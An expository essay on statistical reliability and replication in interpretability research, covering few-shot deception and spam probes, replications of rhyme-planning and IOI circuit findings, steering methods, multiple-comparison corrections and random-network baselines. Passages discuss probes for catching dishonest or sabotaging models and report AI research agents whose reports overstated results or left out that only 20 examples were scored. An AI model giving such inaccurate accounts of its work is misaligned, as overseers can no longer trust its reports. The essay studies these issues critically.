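If misbehaviour is rare, researchers may have thousands of normal responses but only a few bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra normal examples help. They trained probes on between 1 and 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had. One task was to recognise spam emails, using Gemma 2 9B and 1,750 negatives. The other was to recognise dishonest answers on MASK, using Llama 3.3 70B and 340 negatives. They kept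 only examples for which the model itself could give the right answer, and repeated the training with ten seeds.

The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probe types with the highest AUROC. The text messages are a second spam test for probes trained only on emails.

| Test | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
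|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten or fewer positive examples, the extra negatives improved both scores on the task the probes had trained for. With 50 or more, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, but the gain in recall on the honesty task did not. On text messages, when positives were scarce, the extra negatives raised AUROC but lowered recall. Recall is the more relevant score for catching spam with few false alarms.

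Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam in the style of the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number to ten or twenty times the original made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, though not with every increase in size.

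I think the paper's title overstates these results. The table shows gains over balanced training, but a gain of 0.093 in recall doesn't by itself make a probe reliable. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern model and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Sabotage is a harder problem, and the probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving with more data at 153,000 training rows.

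A few positive examples can be enough to train a useful probe if the model already represents the property clearly, negatives are plentiful, and the probe will be used on the same kind of text it was trained on. Testing the probe takes more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure recall because they had held out a test set with as many positive examples as negative ones. A company that had found only three real cases of sabotage could train on them but would have none left for a test. If it found three more and the probe detected all three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall would run from 44 to 100 per cent.

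Collecting more examples narrows that interval only for the kind of example collected. Three hundred honest answers to trivia questions would be enough to set a threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on trivia, but the same threshold might produce constant false alarms on fiction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

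## What happened when published findings were repeated?

Researchers can repeat an interpretability result by re-running the original code, rebuilding the experiment from its description, or testing the claim on other models or prompts. Only a re-run should give the same numbers, and even that can fail. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found that one experiment's main probability went from 0.777 to 0.687 when the underlying software changed, even though the model weights were the same. When a rebuilt experiment gives a different result, the original description may have left something out, as with the deception probe whose published threshold method differed from its code. A claim that fails on a new model can still be correct for the original one.

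The re-analyses of factual recall in GPT-2 XL and of the IOI circuit's faithfulness used the original models but changed how researchers scored or ablated them. Most later attempts to repeat a finding also changed the model, which makes different results harder to explain.

### Does a model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70 per cent of the time.

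The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP layers using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic has released neither the model nor this transcoder, so in September 2026 Jacopin rebuilt the experiment with public transcoders on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The rebuilt experiment covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

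Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. At one token position, Jacopin suppressed features for the rhyme the poem called for, injected a feature for a different rhyme, and measured the probability of the injected word as the next token. Repeating this at every position gives a curve of that probability by position.

The shape of the curve matched the original in all seven combinations, with almost no effect except at a single position. That position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh, never the line break. At the end of the prompt, a feature can raise the probability of the next word directly, without any plan. Random features also had their largest effect there in 25 of 30 tests, although they never raised the probability of their own favoured word above 0.003. The location of the peak is therefore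 poor evidence of planning in these models.

The table shows five of the seven combinations, each at its best strength.

| Model and transcoder | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 0.00000005 | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 0.000001 | 0.853 | 806,260 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | 33,860 | 25 |
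| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 features per layer | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 | 157 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 features per layer | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 16 | 5 |

Only the first two interventions would noticeably change what the model writes. In the third row, the probability rises almost 34,000-fold but stays below 1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues published neither a baseline probability nor a steering strength, so Jacopin had no original ratio to compare with and had to search for the strength. The choice of injected feature mattered even more. In the third row, Jacopin first used the top feature for the rhyme group and got a ratio of 3.5, then used a feature closer to the specific target word and got 33,860.

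These missing details could explain why the effect differed in size, but not where it appeared, because none of the eight strengths Jacopin tried produced an effect at a line break.

### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test that ended the prompt at the line break and had the model write the whole last line. With an intervention at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, "around", compared with none without the intervention. The intervention hardly changed the rhyme, with 38 lines ending in the "around" rhyme group, compared with 21 without it.

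Even this small increase depends on counting lines that simply end in "around". Without those, the totals are 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also counted only the lines that did not contain "around" at all, found none with the intervention and 17 without it, and concluded that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own. That conclusion doesn't follow, because 703 of the steered lines contained "around", which left only 17 to count. At the unsteered rate of about 2 per cent, fewer than one of those 17 would have ended in the right group. The experiment could have detected a change in about 6 per cent of lines, so it does rule out an effect close to the original 70 per cent for these features.

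Jacopin may have tested the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing backwards from the word the model wrote. Jacopin lacked the tools to do this with the public transcoders, and instead searched for features that directly raise the logits of rhyming words. A plan could be stored in features that don't raise those logits. Jacopin also checked every active feature in one prompt per combination, and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were about as common at line breaks as in the middle of a line, or less common. But this check could miss the same features, because it also relied on which words each feature promotes.

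Activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent. The line break did not control the rhyme in Gemma, although it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma might still have held a plan there without needing it, because it could attend to the original rhyme word.

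### Is the difference due to the size of the model?

The difference between models is the most likely explanation, since patching had no effect either, but size alone does not account for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched the line break in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. This clearly redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in 63 per cent of the lines at the best layer, and had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

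The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled lines for each. Rates for single pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs to get a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. The contrast with the other models is much larger than that uncertainty. In a second test, which used steering vectors based on 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes, the effect also appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

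Whether a finding appears to replicate also depends on the type of evidence. Ma and Rui trained probes that could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families. The patches show that two of these models make almost no use of this information, so someone who used only probes would have wrongly concluded that the planning result replicated in all three.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a more limited kind of planning in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has an active feature for "accountant" that leads it to write "an" instead of "a". When they switched off such features, the model became worse at choosing "an". When writing couplets, the larger models often rhymed but seldom planned far ahead. The claim that language models can prepare for a word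 before writing it therefore has support beyond Claude, but only some models settle a rhyme at the line break.

### Steering methods on more models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three steering methods whose original studies had covered only a handful of models. One of them, DoLa, compares a model's final token probabilities with those it would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. It favours tokens whose probability has risen, on the idea that factual knowledge appears in the later layers. The original results came from Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models from seven families, using the best settings they found for each. The table shows the share of probability each model gave to true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

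| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, as first published | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Llama 7B, corrected score | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

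A scoring error explains about half of the original gain. The 2024 calculation left out the softmax, so it added up numbers that were not true log-probabilities, and an answer's score could rise or fall just because the answer was longer. With the softmax restored, the gain on Llama 7B fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The other failures come from the choice of model. In eight of the ten models, DoLa improved the result by no more than 0.01 or made it worse. Da Silva and colleagues suspect this is because right and wrong answers start to become more probable at the same layer, so an earlier layer does little to help tell them apart.

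Pythia's gain also depended on the prompts. On FACTOR, where the model must choose the factual continuation of a news text, DoLa lowered Pythia's accuracy from 51 to 48 per cent.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model that sees several pairs of countries and capitals can usually supply the capital of another country. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the model's state on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the model's complete state at one layer on a prompt with examples, and researchers use it to replace the state on a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models and 11 tasks. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples.

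| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Many of the failures with function vectors were due to the settings. The original study found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J, but Mistral 7B v0.3 needed at least 128 on country capitals. Anyone who kept the original settings would have blamed the model for some failures that a different number of heads or a stronger vector could fix.

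Searching for the best settings also makes the method look better than it is. For a model with 32 layers, Da Silva and colleagues tried up to 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, and reported the best result on the same 50 word pairs. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 50 pairs has a standard error of almost 6 points, so some of the best settings probably scored well partly by chance. Even with this advantage, function vectors fell short of 90 per cent of the five-example accuracy for nearly half of the pairings of model and task. The researchers found no architectural feature that predicted which models would respond.

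A method's effect can also replicate on one model and reverse on another. Jacopin rebuilt a steering experiment from *What's the plan?* with the same prompts and settings. As in the original, the steering vector cut the share of lines that rhymed in Llama 3.2 3B, from 60 to 30 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share by 20 percentage points. The vector was about ten times as long in Gemma, so the same multiplier steered the model much more strongly, but the direction of the effect still differed after Jacopin adjusted for this.

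### The same algorithm with different heads

The general algorithm for IOI (indirect object identification) is one of the better-replicated findings. The model detects the repeated name, steers the name mover heads away from it, and copies the other name. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for these steps in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training.

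For each step in the circuit, the researchers ablated the heads that appeared to perform it and measured how much the logit difference fell. They divided this by the fall from ablating every head that could have affected the same point in the circuit. The ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. It stayed roughly stable after the circuit had formed.

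Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while the model went on solving the task. A claim that head 4.6 was a name mover would therefore have been false for a later version of the same model, although a description of the steps the model used would still have been correct.

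Some details also differed between model families. GPT-2 small's negative name movers have counterparts in Pythia, but these mostly lower the repeated name's logit, which helps with the task. Pythia-160M lacks one type of head that detects repeated names in the larger models.

Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts from the original IOI generator, so they tested new models but not new wordings. The Pythia models all share the same training data, which could make them more alike than models from different companies. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which more algorithms could solve, may give less consistent results.

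Attention heads of the right type may not do the same job on every prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports that heads can pass the three usual checks and still fail when researchers transfer their activations between prompts. The checks test whether removing a head harms performance on the task, whether a probe can read the relevant information from it, and whether restoring it repairs the damage.

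### When AI agents repeat the experiments

Repeating studies by hand is slow, so several groups now use AI agents. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which another AI agent had repeated a published study, ten in which an agent had worked on an open question, and ten repositories by human researchers.

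One of the repeated studies examined a circuit for predicting acronyms. The agent's report gave the circuit a logit correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because the agent's code scored only the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset. The report left out the 20-example limit, and the human expert who checked the same project did not notice the problem.

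In another project, an agent repeated the IOI study and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference, which means the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Running the code again would not have fixed this, because the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from the number. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent's model had memorized the published result from its training data.

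AI agents made both errors, so the errors are not evidence against the original papers. The human repositories also had problems. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. More than 90 per cent of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. A project counted as failing if it missed a single item in any of three runs, and one item checked for needlessly repeated code, so this figure is not the share of findings that were wrong.

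Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave AI systems one claim from each of 16 recent papers and had them design a test of it without seeing the paper or its code. Human experts rated the work. Mechanist, the system built for the study, scored 87 per cent for its use of data, 83 for experimental design, 92 for execution and 86.5 for analysis. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower.

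These percentages measure how carefully the agents worked, not how many of the claims held up. Part of the rating depended on whether an agent's conclusion agreed with the original paper or plausibly explained why it did not. The ratings are therefore suitable for comparing agents but hard to use as an independent check on the papers.

The comparison shows how easily a rebuilt experiment can differ from the original. One test required a particular steering method, but Claude Code used a different one. It also kept the steering strength fixed, while Mechanist chose the strength using separate data. Since the best strength in the poetry experiments ranged from 1 to 25, a failed replication at one fixed strength is weak evidence against the original claim.

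Agreement with a published result can be just as hard to interpret. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each component does. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could list many heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory. On another task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

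To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results on IOI with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then dropped sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain its success. But at moderate noise levels, the agent may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

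The agent's explanations sometimes differed from the published ones because the published ones were too simple. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 passages of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. The original label came from a study of IOI prompts, so the different prompts may explain the disagreement. Scoring the agent against the published label would have counted its more accurate description as a mistake.

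## Which tests and reports would show that a result is solid?

The original data can show whether chance alone would have produced a result, before anyone repeats the experiment on another model. For example, Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, 4.6 per cent of values lie that far out, so the rule would mark 6 or 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads even if the effects were only normally distributed noise.

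Zhang and Nanda detected seven attention heads when they swapped names in the prompts and measured logit difference. All seven belong to the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had already published. Seven heads drawn at random would all fall inside that circuit about three times in a million, so the identity of the detected heads is evidence, though their number is not.

### Many tests, some false positives

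A significance test compares each head's average effect with its own standard error over the prompts, whereas the two-standard-deviation rule compares heads with one another. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, an inactive head has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so 144 inactive heads would give about seven false positives. A search over GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would give about 1,600 if all were inactive. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

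*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic prompt editing, contrasts the two usual corrections for testing many hypotheses at once. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent. For 144 heads the threshold becomes 0.00035, so a head's average has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.

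The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which

p(k) ≤ k × q / m,

and keeps the first k results, where q is the share of false positives they will accept. Take five heads with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.6. Bonferroni requires 0.01 or less and keeps one head. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.05 keeps four, because the fourth value, 0.03, is below 4 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.04.

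Some interpretability papers now correct for multiple comparisons. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether the same heads serve both sycophancy and lying, using three kinds of intervention on six models. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over all 18 combinations of intervention and model, 14 results remained significant, including activation patching in every model. The paper attributes the other four to limits of the tests, such as a model that already had the maximum score.

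The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders, which can produce tens of thousands of features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to sentiment among the 512 most active ones in a layer of Pythia-70M. The method gives every feature a fake copy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the sentiment labels. A classifier then chooses between originals and fakes. The number of fakes that beat their originals by some margin estimates how many originals won by that margin through luck. With a target of at most 10 per cent false findings, 129 features passed.

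Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because the method limits false positives and not misses. When two features carry the same information, the classifier may use only one of them. The fakes are also built on the assumption that activations are roughly normal, which is doubtful for features that are zero on most sentences.

### One result picked from many analyses

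These corrections cover only the tests a researcher counts. Miller and colleagues identified six decisions in an ablation test. The options they listed allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, not counting the choice of score, although not all of the combinations make sense.

Suppose a researcher tries every combination of three scores, two corruptions and three thresholds, for a total of 18 analyses. If there is no real effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 per cent. Analyses of the same prompts are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. An honest researcher can report a false positive this way by stopping at the first combination that gives a sensible picture.

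Researchers can follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to compute many scores, as long as they report all of them. Choosing the main analysis before seeing the results has the same benefit as reporting every score, and leaves a single test that needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Testing a circuit against random ones

A faithfulness of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised five statistical tests to answer this and related questions. They ran the tests on two circuits compiled into tiny transformers and on four that researchers had found in trained models. Those four handle IOI, the later-year task, Python documentation, and induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier (such as completing "Vernon Dursley and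 Petunia Durs" with "ley").

Each test has a null hypothesis, a statement assumed to be true unless the data contradict it. In the first three tests the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not contradict it. In the last two it describes an unremarkable circuit, so a circuit passes only if the data contradict it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Found circuits that passed |
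|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection of the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added one, in over 90% of comparisons | Induction, Python documentation |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than less than 90% of random circuits | All four |
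| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four against random circuits from the rest of the model; all but Python documentation against random circuits from the whole model |

The compiled circuits passed the first three tests, as expected. The sufficiency test gives the best evidence that the found circuits are not accidents. To pass it, a candidate has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. The other two, from much smaller models, passed against random circuits containing 30 per cent of the connections.

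The IOI and later-year circuits were still larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the later-year circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The result for Python documentation is unclear, because that circuit is counted as minimal in the main text, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones.

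None of the discovered circuits came close to equivalence with the model. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24 per cent of prompts, and the others did so on at most 10 per cent. But this test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that makes large errors equally often in both directions passes.

A circuit can also pass the first three tests because the dataset is too small. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, while the IOI and Python circuits failed with 0.01, even though the measured dependence was 0.001 in all three cases. These values are not strictly comparable between tasks, but the induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, and a larger one might have changed the result. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real violation.

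In the partial necessity test on IOI and the later-year task, replacing the entire model's activations oddly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This was true when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues advise against judging a circuit by this kind of damage alone. They also warn that researchers could try different settings until a circuit passes.

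### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, in which probes, autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method explains a random network, which has learned nothing, as well as it explains a trained one, then its success on the trained network is poor evidence of anything that network learned.

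The proposed remedy is to run the same method on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough for one planned test at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs p ≤ 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks.

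The paper applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. At every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but never significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. A random network still passes on which words it received, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with a bad review. In Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could predict the coordinates of places from the embeddings alone, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Probes on the last trained layers did better than those on the random layers, so in this case the trained layers had added something to the embeddings.

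Autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with trained weights and with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

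### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons* goes further than a random baseline. It proposes treating every explanation as an estimate, like the average height of a population calculated from a sample. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer about the network (such as what the output would be if a given head were switched off), which kinds of explanation count (such as circuits of up to 500 connections), and how to measure errors. The risk of an explanation e is then

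L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. A circuit search estimates the explanation with the lowest risk from a limited number of prompts, so its result should come with a margin of error and a comparison with alternatives. Besides random weights, these could be shuffled labels or a partly trained copy of the model.

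Sometimes several explanations tie for the lowest risk. In the paper's smallest example, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone gives the right output when B is ablated to zero, and B alone does when A is ablated. Both one-unit circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small, so adding prompts cannot distinguish between them.

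Intervening on individual units can distinguish these circuits. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The paper uses the term "identifiability" for the ability to single out one explanation, and attributes much of the field's instability to a lack of identifiability.

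### Objections to the dead-salmon argument

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and an autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. If trained and random networks get similar scores, the score cannot separate learned features from inherited ones, but this does not show that the features are false. The trained and random models did differ on another measure. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in the random models.

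Tests that use partly random networks are even harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) examines one that randomises the top layers of an image classifier. A method does well if its explanations then change completely. But the lower layers still work as before, so an accurate explanation should keep some of its old form. A method can therefore do badly because it describes the altered network correctly.

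Random weights are a weak comparison for circuits. A random network has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so there is no behaviour to explain, and normalised faithfulness would divide by a number close to zero. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues avoided this division by shuffling a trained model's weights and measuring how closely circuits in the shuffled model could match the original model's output. The search methods did worse on the shuffled model, as they should. Random circuits inside the trained model, as in the sufficiency test, are a more demanding comparison because the trained model can do the task.

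The proposal also lets researchers choose the questions, so they could pick ones that favour a preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons* allows this as long as researchers disclose the choice. Its example with two units works because the reader already knows which units to force. The paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where backup routes may be active only on some prompts. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That seems right, provided researchers don't later test those hypotheses on the same prompts.

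### Should a circuit come out the same every time?

Méloux and colleagues make three proposals for reports on circuits:

- Repeat the search on bootstrap samples, and report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much their error varies.
- Justify the settings of the search, and disclose it if the circuit appears only under some of them.
- Vary the corruption. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with noise of different strengths, the overlap between circuits was least consistent at a strength of about 0.2.

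They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results would pass, and its circuit has a single connection. Current practice also uses far fewer than 100 samples. *CircuitKIT* reports the average over three, which gives three pairs of circuits to compare instead of the 4,950 that 100 samples would give.

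The bar is also harder to meet for small circuits. Two circuits of seven connections each fail if they differ in one, while two circuits of 100 can differ in 11 and still pass. Méloux and colleagues also note that the index counts every connection equally, so it could hide a stable core if the unimportant connections around it vary.

A more basic objection is that different circuits can do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such circuits by finding one IOI circuit in GPT-2, then repeating the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

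But the experiment does not show that GPT-2 normally runs two separate mechanisms. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 46 per cent of prompts, although it still contained 93 per cent of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, half the actual overlap. Chen and colleagues also found an IOI circuit of three connections, which suggests that giving the right name a higher probability is too easy a requirement.

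The 0.8 threshold therefore suits claims about particular connections. For the claim that a circuit is enough to perform a task, a more informative test is to run each bootstrap circuit on prompts that weren't used to build it. A report can give both results, along with the share of samples in which each connection appeared.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a certain set of 500 connections in GPT-2 small is enough to choose the right name in IOI sentences. The plan below needs 80 templates with ten prompts each. The researcher uses 60 of the templates to find the circuit and the other 20 to test it.

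| Step | What it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the main score, the ablation and the pass mark in advance | A result picked from many analyses | A page of writing |
| Report two other scores | Changes in tokens other than the two names; averages that depend on a few prompts | Almost nothing, since all scores come from the same runs |
| Resample whole templates | Error bars that are too narrow; connections selected by chance | Little, if the search saves its scores for each prompt |
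| Test on held-out wordings | A circuit that works only in familiar sentences | Writing 20 more templates |
| Compare with 100 random circuits of the same size | A score that many circuits would reach | 20,000 short runs |
| Publish the results for every prompt | Failures hidden by the average | A file of 800 rows |

The main score could be faithfulness in logit difference, calculated as a ratio of means, with every connection outside the circuit taking its value from the corrupted prompt. The pass mark could be 0.8, a common target in automatic searches, though no pass mark has a firm basis. Mechanistic Validity's online guide *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery* treats a score of 95 to 105 per cent as a full explanation but does not derive those limits.

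Two other useful measures are KL divergence and the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model have the same top token. If the circuit passes the faithfulness test but its top token often differs from the model's, the researcher can still claim that the circuit chooses between the names, but not that it reproduces the model's output.

To resample by template, the researcher draws 60 templates with replacement, keeps all ten prompts of each, and selects the circuit again. With edge attribution patching, this needs no new runs of the model, because the researcher only has to average the saved scores again. For 600 prompts and 32,491 connections, those scores take up about 80 megabytes. A step-by-step search such as ACDC is much slower because it has to start again for every sample.

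The researcher also has to calculate the error bar on the final score from the variation between templates. If faithfulness averages 0.86 on the 20 held-out templates, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between templates, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.77 to 0.95, so the true value could be below the pass mark. If single prompts had a standard deviation of 0.30 and the researcher treated all 200 as independent, the interval would run from 0.82 to 0.90 and would seem to rule out a true value below the pass mark.

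Someone other than the researcher should write the held-out templates, which should include both name orders. A separate set of sentences in which "Mary" also occurs twice would test whether the circuit's margin shrinks when the model's does. The published circuit's margin did not shrink on such sentences. If the researcher changes the circuit after seeing the results, the next test needs new templates. Choosing between candidate circuits also needs its own set of templates, because Geng and colleagues found that the more faithful candidate was sometimes the worse one on new prompts.

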